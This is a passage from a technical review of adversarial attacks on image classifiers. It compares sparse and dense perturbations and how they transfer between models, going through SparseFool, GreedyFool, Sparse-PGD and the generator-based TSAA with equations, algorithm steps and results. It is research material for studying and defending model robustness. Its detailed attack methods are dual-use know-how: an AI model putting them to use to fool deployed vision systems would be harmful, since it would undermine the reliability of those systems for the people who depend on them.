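# Sparse versus dense adversarial perturbations and their transfer between image classifiers

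## Pixel counts, budgets and transfer between classifiers

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. For example, adding the right pattern to a photograph of a dog may make a neural network label it an ostrich. Szegedy and co-workers discovered the effect in 2013, and thousands of papers on attacks and defences have followed (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*).

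The same perturbation often fools several classifiers, which is called transfer. Transfer matters for security because attackers rarely have access to the internals of the system they want to fool. They need full access to only one classifier, the source model, to compute the perturbation, and can then try the perturbed image on a victim model whose weights they have never seen. Researchers call success on the source model "white-box" and success on the victim model "black-box".

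Dense perturbations change nearly every pixel slightly, while sparse ones leave a substantial share of the pixels unchanged. The limit the attacker works under mostly determines which kind an attack produces.

### Why a limit on each value changes every pixel

A colour image is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. A classifier turns the list into one score per class and reports the class with the highest score. During training, engineers adjust the classifier's weights to lower a loss J, a number that is large when the correct class does badly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image so that J goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that takes a single step:

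η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and η the perturbation. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each colour value, how fast J rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The per-pixel bound ε is the most that any value may change. The attacker computes the gradient once, raises by ε every value where doing so increases J, and lowers the others by ε. This changed the label that GoogLeNet, an early deep classifier, gave to a photograph, with ε no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

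Such small steps suffice because there are so many of them. If a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m, the gradient-sign perturbation shifts the score by ε·m·n. For a fixed bound ε, the shift grows with n, and a colour image of 299×299 pixels has 268,203 values.

The same sum explains why the perturbation is dense. The bound applies to each value separately, so leaving one value unchanged loses its contribution without allowing a larger change to any other. The best perturbation under such a bound therefore changes every value whose gradient is not exactly zero. In *GreedyFool*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran an iterated version of the gradient-sign attack on images of 89,401 pixels. The attack changed between 80,372 and 87,870 pixels, depending on ε.

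When the number of changed pixels is limited, the attacker looks for the few pixels that matter most and changes them by a large amount, because a pixel counts the same whether it moves by 1 or by 255. The number of pixels needed also depends on ε, the maximum change allowed per pixel, so a pixel count means little unless ε is also given. Dong and colleagues' sparse attack, GreedyFool, needed a median of 27 pixels at ε = 255, which leaves the change per pixel unrestricted. It needed 222.5 at ε = 10 and 1,121 at ε = 2.5.

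### Four measures of size

Researchers write these limits as norms, which measure the size of a perturbation with a single number. For example, a four-pixel greyscale image could have the perturbations A = (0, 3, 0, −4) and B = (2, −2, 2, −2).

| Norm | What it measures | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 7 | 8 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of their squares | 5 | 4 |
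| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 | 2 |

Perturbation A is smaller than B under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An attacker who minimises ℓ∞ will therefore choose B, which is dense. In general, perturbations are sparse when the attacker minimises ℓ0 and become increasingly dense with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024, *AttackBench*).

Researchers count changes to colour images in different ways. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, count each changed colour value separately, so their count for the same perturbation can be up to three times as high.

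### Why ℓ1 stands in for the pixel count

The natural way to look for a sparse perturbation r is to minimise its ℓ0 norm while requiring the classifier's label to change. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) states the problem this way and notes that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. Trying every combination is infeasible because the number of ways to pick 411 pixels out of 89,401 has more than 1,100 digits.

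If a single weighted sum decided the label, the attacker could rank the pixels by their effect and change the top ones, however many combinations there were. The problem becomes hard when several conditions have to hold together, or when the effect of one pixel depends on the others, as it does in a deep network. *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (2014) contains a proof that a related problem is hard, that of finding a sparse solution (one with few non-zero entries) to a system of linear equations. The proof uses a puzzle already known to be NP-hard, which is to decide, given a set of items and a list of triples of them, whether some of the triples cover every item exactly once. Each such puzzle can be translated into a system of equations, so a fast method for finding sparse solutions would also solve the puzzle quickly.

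Attacks usually minimise ℓ1 instead. Unlike ℓ0, it changes gradually as the perturbation changes. It is also convex, so if the constraints are linear, a descent search does not get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Minimising ℓ1 also tends to leave some pixels unchanged. Suppose an attack on two pixels succeeds once 2a + b reaches 4, where a and b are the two changes. The smallest ℓ1 solution is a = 2, b = 0, which changes only one pixel. The smallest ℓ2 solution (a = 1.6, b = 0.8) and the smallest ℓ∞ solution (a = b = 4/3) change both. In this example the ℓ1 solution also minimises ℓ0, but Modas and colleagues note that this holds only under some conditions.

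σ-zero uses another substitute for the count, in which each changed value δ contributes δ²/(δ² + σ), where σ is a small constant. A tiny change contributes almost nothing and a large one almost 1. Minimising this sum leaves many values close to but not exactly zero, so the attack needs a separate step that sets the smallest ones to zero.

### Going past the point of success

The attacker also needs a number that measures how close the attack is to succeeding. Many of the sparse attacks use a loss from Carlini and Wagner. In its untargeted form, where any wrong label will do, it is

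L = max( Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i , −κ )

where Z_i is the classifier's score for class i before it converts scores to probabilities. The first term is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class has 9 and the runner-up 7, the margin is 2, and the attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. For a targeted attack, which must produce one chosen label, the first term becomes the highest score among all other classes minus the score of the chosen one.

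The confidence setting κ determines where the attack stops. With κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as the wrong class's score equals the correct class's, whereas with κ = 5 it keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 5.

Perturbations transferred better with a higher confidence requirement, κ, when Dong and colleagues built them on DenseNet-161 with ε = 255 and tried them on two victim models. Raising κ from 0 to 6 increased the share of images that fooled ResNet-50 from 17.00% to 32.33%, and the share that fooled VGG-16 from 23.33% to 48.00%. The median number of changed pixels also rose, from 32 to 97. *TREND* (2020), a paper on robust ensembles of classifiers, suggests that attacks with no confidence requirement transfer less well because they tend to find images that barely fool the source model, with changes tailored to that one network. Carlini and Wagner had already found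 that transfer rises with κ, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

κ is not a cure-all, though. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 image classifiers, raising it helped the ℓ2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack only slightly. That attack still transferred much worse than the iterated gradient-sign attack, and a higher κ also lowered its success on the source model.

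### Smallest change or fixed budget

Cinà, Rony and colleagues divide attacks into two families. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Fixed-budget attacks search for the most damaging perturbation within a set limit, such as a value of ε or a number of pixels.

Researchers usually report the median perturbation size for a minimum-norm attack and the success rate at a given budget for a fixed-budget attack. The same attack can look very different under these two statistics. For example, GreedyFool at ε = 10 eventually fooled the classifier Inception-v3 on every image, with the median of 222.5 pixels given above, but it succeeded on only 47.20% of images within a budget of 200 pixels. Dong and colleagues point out that an attack with a preset pixel count must use all of those pixels, including many it does not need.

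A minimum-norm attack with κ = 0 stops just past the source model's decision boundary, so a victim model with a slightly different boundary may well still classify the image correctly. The iterated gradient-sign attack is usually run with a fixed ε and can go well past the boundary. Comparing a sparse attack of the first kind with a dense attack of the second therefore changes both the number of pixels and the margin, so if the sparse attack transfers worse, the pixel count may not be the cause.

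### Counting successes on the victim model

The transfer rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim model misclassifies, but papers calculate it differently. Akhtar and colleagues define the "fooling rate" as the percentage of adversarial images that get an incorrect prediction, which includes images the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, count only images that the victim model classified correctly before the attack. Modas and colleagues count an image as misclassified when the perturbation changes the classifier's label, whether or not the original label was right.

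Suppose a victim model misclassifies 10 of 100 clean images. The perturbations make it misclassify 30 of the other 90 and leave its 10 original wrong predictions unchanged. The rate is 40% by the first definition, 33.3% by the second and 30% by the third. Differences of a few percentage points between papers therefore mean little, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

Nearly all of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Four of the classifiers that recur are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image:

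- Inception-v3 applies filters of several sizes side by side, and takes images of 299×299 pixels.
- ResNet-50 has 50 layers, with shortcuts that carry a signal past some of them. It usually takes images of 224×224 pixels.
- VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 layers.
- DenseNet-161 feeds each layer the output of all earlier layers in the same block.

Unlike convolutional networks, Vision Transformers cut the image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Song and Jung used five of them as victim models: ViT-Small, DeiT-Small, TNT-Small, Swin-Tiny and Twins-Small. Perturbations built on ResNet-50 fooled these five far less often than they fooled other convolutional networks.

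### Density, and the word "sparsity"

Density is the number of changed pixels divided by the number of pixels in the image. Several papers call this figure "sparsity". In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021), for example, an attack with "100% sparsity" changes every pixel, and a lower "sparsity" means a sparser perturbation. Song and Jung use the word in the same way.

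The figure is also usually an average over many images. Song and Jung found that, for two attacks with a mean density of about 11%, more than 60% of the individual perturbations changed over 10% of the pixels. An attack with a mean density near 10% may therefore exceed a 10% limit on some images.

Percentages hide how many pixels are involved, and the count depends on the size of the image:

| Density | Pixels changed at 299×299 (of 89,401) | Pixels changed at 224×224 (of 50,176) |
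| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03% | 27 | 15 |
| 0.46% | 411 | 231 |
| 10% | 8,940 | 5,018 |
| 39.26% | 35,100 | 19,700 |

He et al. report results with 0.46% of pixels changed at ε = 255 and with 39.26% changed at ε = 10. They treat both as sparse, though the ε = 10 perturbation changes about 85 times as many pixels. Their claim that sparse perturbations can transfer as well as dense ones is based on the 39.26% case, in which about 54,300 pixels keep their original values. A further question is whether a dense perturbation still fools other classifiers after an attacker restores most of its pixels to their original values.

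## Attacks that search for the fewest pixels

SparseFool and GreedyFool look for the smallest set of pixels that fools the source model. They succeed by changing a fraction of a percent of the image's pixels, but their perturbations usually fail on other classifiers. One possible cause is the small number of pixels, and another is that both attacks normally stop as soon as the source model's label changes.

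### How SparseFool chooses pixels

SparseFool builds on DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest point on the resulting boundary, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool normally minimises the ℓ2 norm and produces dense perturbations. Minimising the ℓ1 norm instead makes them sparse, but the few changed pixels then need such large changes that their values often leave the valid range of 0 to 255. Modas and colleagues found that this ℓ1 version fooled VGG-16 on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19. When they clipped the values back to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%. Clipping at each iteration did not help either.

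SparseFool therefore takes the range into account while it chooses the pixels. It relies on earlier findings that the decision boundaries of deep networks are nearly flat close to a typical image, so that a plane approximates them well. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool from the current image x to find a nearby boundary point, x_B.
2. Compute w, the gradient of the wrong class's score at x_B minus the gradient of the original class's score there. Each entry of w gives the rate at which the wrong class gains on the original one as a colour value rises. The plane consists of all images z for which wᵀ(z − x_B) = 0.
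3. Take the colour value with the largest entry |w_d| and change it by |wᵀ(x − x_B)| / |w_d|, which is just enough to reach the plane.
4. If this takes the value out of range, stop at 0 or 255, exclude that value from further changes, and return to step 3 with the next largest entry.
5. On reaching the plane, check the classifier's label. If it has not changed, start a new round from the new image.

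For example, suppose an image has three colour values, 200, 100 and 50, with w = (4, 2, 1), and wᵀx must rise by 500 to reach the plane. The first value would have to rise by 125 to do this alone, but it can rise by only 55 before reaching the maximum of 255, which adds 220 to wᵀx. Raising the second value by 140, to 240, adds the remaining 280. The third stays at 50.

The attack may take several rounds because the boundary is flat only locally, and a large change to a few pixels can move the image to where the plane no longer approximates the boundary. A parameter λ makes the attack aim at a plane somewhat beyond the boundary. With larger values of λ, the attack succeeds more often and in fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

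SparseFool does not find the smallest possible number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, it changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels to fool a VGG-19 network. The "one-pixel attack", an evolutionary search that increases the number of pixels only when it fails with fewer, needed 0.15%. But it took 103 seconds per image, compared with 0.34 seconds for SparseFool, and Modas and colleagues considered it too slow to run on ImageNet.

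### SparseFool on ImageNet

Modas and colleagues ran SparseFool on 4,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers. It fooled each classifier on every image, with median densities between 0.14% and 0.29%, in 5 to 10 seconds per image. They then tried the perturbations built on three of the networks on the other two:

| Source model | Median density | Fooled VGG-16 | Fooled ResNet-101 | Fooled DenseNet-161 |
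| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.18% | 100% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23% | 25.3% | 100% | 12.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.29% | 28.2% | 17.5% | 100% |
| None (random changes) | see text | 18.2% | 13.2% | 14.5% |

The last row comes from a control experiment. For each classifier, Modas and colleagues picked random colour values, as many in each channel as SparseFool typically changed on that classifier, and set each one to 0 or 255. They used this to show that SparseFool's choice of pixels matters on the source model, but it also provides a baseline for transfer. Three of the six transfer rates are lower than the rate for random changes on the same victim. The comparison is rough, because the random changes always use extreme values and can touch more distinct pixels. Still, conspicuous noise alone may explain some of the transfer.

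Modas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are "mostly network dependent", though they see some shared information. In all three networks, the changed pixels gather around important parts of the image, such as an animal's head, but they are spread differently in each. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) takes this link between pixel location and image content as a sign of a deep connection between adversarial examples and the features that classifiers learn.

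They also note that perturbations transfer better from larger networks to smaller ones, but the results in the table could also have other explanations. VGG-16 was the easiest network to fool with transferred perturbations, but it was also the most sensitive to random changes. And for every target network, the source network with denser perturbations gave better transfer. Three networks are too few to separate these effects.

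One possible reason that a handful of pixels is so specific to one network is that the broad patterns that count against a class are roughly the same across classifiers, while the effects of individual pixels vary. A dense perturbation adds up small effects over tens of thousands of pixels, so it can push the image in many directions that also affect other models. SparseFool picks the largest entries of one network's w, and an entry may be large partly because of a quirk of that network.

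### GreedyFool's two stages

GreedyFool, by Dong and colleagues, adds pixels until the attack works and then tries to remove some of them. The adding stage starts from the original image and repeats this loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the margin loss at the current, partly changed image.
2. Multiply each pixel's gradient by a visibility weight, which is zero for the 30% of pixels where a change would be easiest to notice. A separate neural network estimates the visibility.
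3. Add the pixels with the largest weighted gradients to the mask. At ε = 255 the attack adds one pixel per round, and at small ε it adds more each time.
4. Adjust all the pixels in the mask, old and new, in the direction that shrinks the margin, keeping each change within ε.

SparseFool treats the effects of the pixels as additive and sets each value once per round. GreedyFool keeps correcting the pixels it has already chosen, so it can account for how each pixel's effect depends on the others. It therefore needs far fewer pixels, with a median of 27 on Inception-v3 at ε = 255, compared with 80.5 for SparseFool.

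Some pixels chosen early become unnecessary once the attack has added later ones. The dropping stage takes the pixel with the smallest change, restores its original value, and tries the rest of the perturbation at a range of strengths up to ε. If any of these versions still fools the source model, the pixel keeps its original value. Otherwise the attack restores the change and marks the pixel as necessary. It continues until it has marked every pixel still in the perturbation.

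At ε = 10, the dropping stage reduced the mean number of changed pixels by 9%, from 607 to 552. Without the visibility weights, it reduced the mean by about 20%, from 537 to 427. The dropped pixels were redundant on the source model, at least once the attack had readjusted the others.

Dong and colleagues also found that sparse perturbations depend heavily on the exact direction of the change. GreedyFool normally changes pixels in proportion to their gradients. When they made it use only the signs, as the dense gradient-sign attack does, the mean number of pixels rose from 537 to 1,149. They report that this choice makes almost no difference for dense attacks. Their explanation is that a dense perturbation can still succeed when some of its many small contributions are wasted, whereas each contribution matters in a sparse one. The same reasoning might apply to transfer, since a victim model's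 gradient differs from the source model's, but they measured only the source model in this experiment.

### Why dropping pixels conflicts with transfer

GreedyFool transfers better with a larger confidence setting κ, which makes the adding stage continue after the label has changed. The dropping stage would undo this, because it removes any pixel that isn't needed to keep the source model's label wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore used only the adding stage in their transfer tests.

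Suppose the wrong class leads by 6 on the source model and by 1 on the victim, and one pixel contributes 2 to the lead on the source and 1.5 on the victim. If the attacker restores this pixel, the source model is still wrong, with a lead of 4, so the pixel is redundant there. On the victim, the lead falls to −0.5 and the correct label returns. A dropping stage could avoid part of this problem by requiring a lead of κ instead of accepting any misclassification, but it would still test each pixel only on the source model.

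Dong and colleagues compared transfer from DenseNet-161 at ε = 255:

| Attack | Median pixels changed | Fooled ResNet-50 | Fooled VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SparseFool | 111 | 15.67% | 26.00% |
| GreedyFool, κ = 0 | 32 | 17.00% | 23.33% |
| GreedyFool, κ = 3 | 65.5 | 24.67% | 35.67% |
| GreedyFool, κ = 6 | 97 | 32.33% | 48.00% |

All the rates are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a test on 300 images. If so, differences of two or three points, such as those between SparseFool and GreedyFool at κ = 0, could easily be due to chance. GreedyFool therefore transferred about as well as SparseFool while changing less than a third as many pixels.

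Raising κ in GreedyFool increases both the margin by which the source model is wrong and the number of pixels changed, so the GreedyFool rows alone cannot separate their effects on transfer. At κ = 6, however, GreedyFool changed slightly fewer pixels than SparseFool and fooled both victim models on roughly twice as many images. The number of pixels cannot explain this gap, though the attacks also differ in other ways.

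### Dense attacks that stop early

If stopping early is part of the problem, dense attacks that stop early should also transfer poorly. Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, provides a test. She built perturbations from 1,000 ImageNet images with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack (κ = 0), which looks for the smallest change that fools the source model, and with an iterated gradient-sign attack (ε = 8), which takes seven steps of size 2.

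| Source model | Victim model | Smallest-change attack | Gradient-sign attack, ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | 6% | 34% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | 11% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 9% | 36% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 17% | 42% |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-19 | 17% | 19% |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 12% | 14% |

The smallest-change attack transferred at 6% to 17%, which is no better than SparseFool's 8.2% to 28.2% on a different set of networks. Lindqvist's figures may overstate transfer because the study did not exclude images that the victim network already misclassified before the attack.

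The ℓ2 attack transfers badly even though it changes far more pixels than GreedyFool. Dong and colleagues ran it on Inception-v3 and rounded the results to whole colour values, which removes some of the smallest changes. Its longer version still changed 26,943 pixels, about 30% of the image and about a thousand times GreedyFool's median of 27.

With VGG-19 or ResNet-50 as the source, the gradient-sign attack transferred two to six times as well as the smallest-change attack. It also made larger changes, up to 8 on the colour scale, while the largest change in an ℓ2 perturbation averaged about 2. With Inception-v3 as the source, it did hardly better than the smallest-change attack. Raising κ to 100 on Inception-v3 brought the ℓ2 attack's transfer rates only to 22% and 17%. Going well past the decision boundary therefore helps in some cases, but the choice of source model also matters.

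Sparsity may still contribute to poor transfer. Lindqvist's results show that dense attacks can also transfer poorly, but they do not show what happens when an attacker varies only the number of perturbed pixels.

### Adding pixels on CIFAR-10

Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality*, varied the number of pixels. Their attack, FAQ, ranks pixels by how strongly each affects the source model's output and keeps a fixed number of the top-ranked ones. It then searches for the sizes of the changes with a particle swarm, a population of candidate solutions that move towards the best ones found so far.

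On CIFAR-10, where images have 1,024 pixels, transfer rose from 41% to 72% as the number of changed pixels rose from 60 (about 6% of the image) to 300 (about 29%). Khormali and colleagues saw the same pattern on their other datasets.

FAQ adds pixels in order of their importance to the source model, so the extra 240 mattered less to it than the first 60. Khormali and colleagues considered about 7% of the pixels enough for a reasonable success rate on the source model. Many of the later pixels were therefore probably nearly redundant there, but using them increased transfer. This fits the idea that fooling a victim model can require changing pixels that need no change to fool the source model.

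But FAQ does not hold the margin fixed as it adds pixels. With 300 pixels, the swarm can find perturbations that go further past the decision boundary, which may account for some of the gain.

The comparison with dense attacks also shows that the share of pixels changed does not by itself predict which of these attacks transfer better. On CIFAR-10, the one-step gradient-sign attack changed 98% of the pixels, and a version with several steps and momentum (which carries over part of each step's direction to the next) changed 81%. Both transferred better than FAQ. An iterated gradient attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 96% and 98% of the pixels, respectively, but transferred worse than FAQ.

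### Sparse-PGD: a fixed number of pixels

Giving two attacks the same pixel budget is the clearest way to rule out pixel count as an explanation. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) did this on CIFAR-10, letting each attack change up to 20 pixels, about 2% of the image, by any amount within the valid range.

Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds a proposed change for every pixel, m is a mask with at most 20 ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel and updates the scores by gradient steps. After each step, it puts the 20 highest-scoring pixels into the mask. If the mask stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack resets the scores to random values to try other pixels.

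There are two versions, which differ in how they update p. One adjusts only the 20 pixels currently in the mask. The other adjusts the proposed changes for all pixels, so that a pixel already has a useful change ready when it enters the mask. Zhong and Liu compared both with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses only the model's outputs:

| Attack, 20 pixels | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to VGG-11 |
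| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse-RS | 28.4% | 37.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, masked pixels only | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, all pixels | 40.0% | 56.7% |

Sparse-PGD transferred 11 to 19 points better with the same number of pixels. The way an attack chooses and sets its pixels clearly matters.

The rates are also much higher than SparseFool's on ImageNet, but the density is about ten times as high, and the images and networks are different. The comparison does not include a dense attack, so we cannot use it to measure how much the 20-pixel limit reduces transfer.

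When Sparse-PGD's perturbations were both built and tested on ResNet-18, they succeeded on only 50.8% to 52.7% of images, although the attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on every image in the paper's main tests. The victim may have been a second ResNet-18, trained separately. If so, moving to a different architecture lowered the success rate surprisingly little. Perturbations built on ResNet-18 by the version that adjusts all pixels fooled VGG-11 slightly more often than they fooled the other ResNet-18.

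### Thinning out a dense perturbation

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, come closest to addressing the question of redundant pixels, because their attack starts from a dense perturbation. They suspect that most of the changes made by the iterated gradient-sign attack could be removed without harming transfer.

The attack first runs ten gradient-sign steps with ε = 4. It then learns a weight for each colour value by minimising a loss with two parts. One part rewards the wrong label, and the other counts the weights that are switched on. A count has no useful gradient, so Lin and colleagues use a narrow bell curve as the gradient around the threshold where a weight switches off. This lets the search switch off borderline weights.

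On VGG-16, the attack fooled the classifier on every ImageNet image by changing an average of 57 colour values. Lin and colleagues call these pixels, but their percentages show that they count colour values, because 57 is 0.04% of the 150,528 colour values in a 224×224 image. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attack changed between 19 and 57 pixels on average. SparseFool needed to change 234 colour values.

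Because there were so few changes, Lin and colleagues could examine what each group of them did. They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a class's score. In one example, VGG-16 misclassified a candle as toilet tissue. Some of the changes, which Lin and colleagues call "obscuring noise", covered the wick, the region that had supported the label "candle". Others, which they call "leading noise", fell within a shape that the network identified as toilet tissue. They describe a similar case in which ResNet-50 misclassified a canoe as a wing.

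These are interpretations of individual images, and a heat map cannot prove that either group of changes is necessary. Modas and colleagues had already noticed something like leading noise on CIFAR-10, where changes that switched the label from "bird" to "plane" seemed to draw parts of a plane. If other classifiers also rely on the wick to recognise a candle, covering it should fool them too, so sparse perturbations could transfer this way. Lin and colleagues did not test this in their transfer experiment.

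The transfer rates they report are very high:

| Source model | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 99.1% | 99.9% (source) | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 87.6% | 86.3% | 99.9% (source) | 89.9% |

These figures appear to favour sparse perturbations, but they are not conclusive because the table of transfer rates does not list the number of changes behind those rates. The average of 57 comes from a separate test on VGG-16 and may not apply.

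The results for the competing attacks are also hard to reconcile with earlier work. GreedyFool fooled its source model on only 19.2% of images when that model was VGG-19 and 9.4% when it was ResNet-101, whereas Dong and colleagues reported 100%. GreedyFool normally keeps adding pixels until it succeeds, so Lin and colleagues may have run it with a tight limit. Most of the other attacks did far better than sparse attacks had in other studies. For example, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack transferred from ResNet-101 to VGG-16 at a rate of 82.6%, compared with the 25.3% that Modas and colleagues had measured for SparseFool. Because almost every method in the table scored this high, the test conditions are probably part of the reason.

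The experiment also does not show that the discarded changes were redundant in the original dense perturbation. The attack restores most values to their originals and enlarges the remaining changes as far as the valid range allows. A colour value of 100 that the gradient-sign attack had moved by 4 can end up moving by 100. The surviving changes may therefore be making up for the lost ones. Lin and colleagues also left the dense starting perturbation out of their transfer table, so readers cannot tell whether making it sparse raised or lowered its transfer.

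## A generator trained to change few pixels

He et al. attribute the poor transfer of earlier sparse attacks to overfitting. SparseFool and GreedyFool attack each image separately by following one network's gradients, so the changes they find may work only on that network and image. He et al. instead train a generator, a neural network that produces a sparse perturbation for any input image in one pass. Later papers call the attack TSAA, short for "transferable sparse adversarial attack".

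### Overfitting one model on one image

A classifier overfits when it does well on its training examples by relying on details that do not recur in other examples. More training examples usually reduce overfitting, because a detail that helps the classifier recognize one picture of a dog rarely helps it recognize a thousand.

He and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attacks. They train the generator, which uses the same weights for every image, on the whole ImageNet training set of more than a million photographs. A change that exploits a quirk of one photograph does little to lower the average loss over the whole set, so training should favour changes that work on many images.

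The generator trains against a single source model, and its loss doesn't reward fooling any other. To expect its perturbations to transfer, He and colleagues also assume that changes effective across many images tend to work across classifiers.

### Separating the size of a change from its place

Generators that produce dense perturbations already existed. He et al. argue that adding an ℓ1 penalty on the perturbation to the training loss, the obvious way to make one sparse, fails because the penalty moves values close to zero without making them exactly zero, so nearly every pixel still changes a little. Setting the small values to zero afterwards discards part of the perturbation, and the rest may no longer fool the classifier.

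An ℓ1 penalty on the perturbation also grows with the size of each change, so moving a colour value by 200 adds 200 times as much to the penalty as moving it by 1. This discourages the few large changes that a sparse attack needs.

He and colleagues therefore write the perturbation as a product,

δ = r ⊙ m

where r holds the proposed change for each colour value and m is a mask with a one or a zero for each pixel. They put the ℓ1 penalty on m alone. A changed pixel then costs 1, however far its colours move, and the penalty equals the pixel count whenever the mask holds only ones and zeros.

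The product itself was not new. *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* had already split perturbations into magnitudes and binary selection factors, for one image at a time, and Sparse-PGD later used a similar product. In TSAA, a trained network outputs both factors:

1. An encoder shrinks the image to a compact code. It has three convolutions that each halve the height and width, followed by six residual blocks (layers with shortcuts, as in ResNet-50).
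2. A magnitude decoder expands the code back to the size of the image and gives three numbers per pixel, one for each colour. Multiplying them by ε gives r, so no change can exceed the per-pixel bound.
3. A mask decoder of the same design expands the same code but gives only one number per pixel, ϱ, between 0 and 1.
4. A threshold τ = 0.5 turns each ϱ into a one or a zero, which gives m.
5. The attack adds r ⊙ m to the image.

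Suppose ε = 10 and the magnitude decoder outputs 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 for some pixel. The proposed change to the pixel is +8 in red, −5 in green and +1 in blue. If ϱ is 0.7, the pixel takes the whole change, and if ϱ is 0.3, it keeps its original colour.

### Training through a threshold

The threshold has no useful gradient, for the same reason that Sparse-PGD's mask of zeros and ones has none. If ϱ rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the mask value stays at 0, so the loss does not change.

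If training leaves out the threshold, the generator can learn fractional mask values, such as 0.4, that apply a change at partial strength. Applying the threshold after training then deletes some of these changes and raises others to full strength, and the result may not fool any classifier.

At each training step, He and colleagues apply the threshold to each pixel with probability p = 0.5, which quantises its ϱ (rounds it to 0 or 1). A quantised pixel passes no gradient back to ϱ through the mask, while the other pixels keep their fractional values and pass gradients back normally. After training, they set p = 1, which quantises every pixel.

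For example, four pixels might go through one training step like this:

| Pixel | ϱ | Random choice | Mask value in this step | Gradient passes through the mask? | Mask value after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | quantise | 1 | no | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | keep | 0.6 | yes | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | quantise | 0 | no | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | keep | 0.4 | yes | 0 |

The last column assumes that ϱ does not change again. The random choices change at each step, so every pixel gets a gradient about half the time. The other half of the mask already has its final form, which keeps the training images fairly close to the ones the attack will produce.

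One sentence in the paper reverses this rule by giving no gradient to pixels that are not quantised. That contradicts the definition just before it and would defeat the purpose of the random choice. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) extends TSAA, and in that version too, training updates only the entries left unquantised.

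### Three losses

The generator minimises the sum

L = L_adv + λ_s ‖m‖₁ + λ_q ‖ϱ − m‖₂

L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss on the source model, with κ = 0. The sparse loss ‖m‖₁ sums the entries of the mask, and the weight λ_s sets the penalty for changing a pixel.

The quantisation loss ‖ϱ − m‖₂ measures how much rounding alters the mask. In the four-pixel example, pixels 2 and 4 contribute nothing because their mask values equal ϱ. Pixels 1 and 3 differ by 0.1 and 0.2, so the loss is √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22. Minimising the loss pushes the ϱ value of 0.9 towards 1 and the value of 0.2 towards 0, so applying the full threshold after training changes the mask less.

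He and colleagues cannot set the density directly, only choose λ_s and measure the density after training the generator. With Inception-v3 as the source and ε = 10, a λ_s of 0.0001 gave a density of 14.47%, or about 12,900 pixels per image. In the formula as written, those pixels add about 1.3 to the loss, the same as a margin of 1.3 in favour of the correct class. Much larger values of λ_s are risky. Ming and colleagues found with their extension that a strong penalty soon drives the whole mask to zero, leaving no perturbation.

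### Comparison with attacks on single images

He and colleagues tested TSAA on 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set against SparseFool, GreedyFool and PGD₀. PGD₀, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), takes gradient steps that increase the classifier's loss. After each step, it keeps the largest pixel changes and undoes the rest to stay within a fixed pixel budget.

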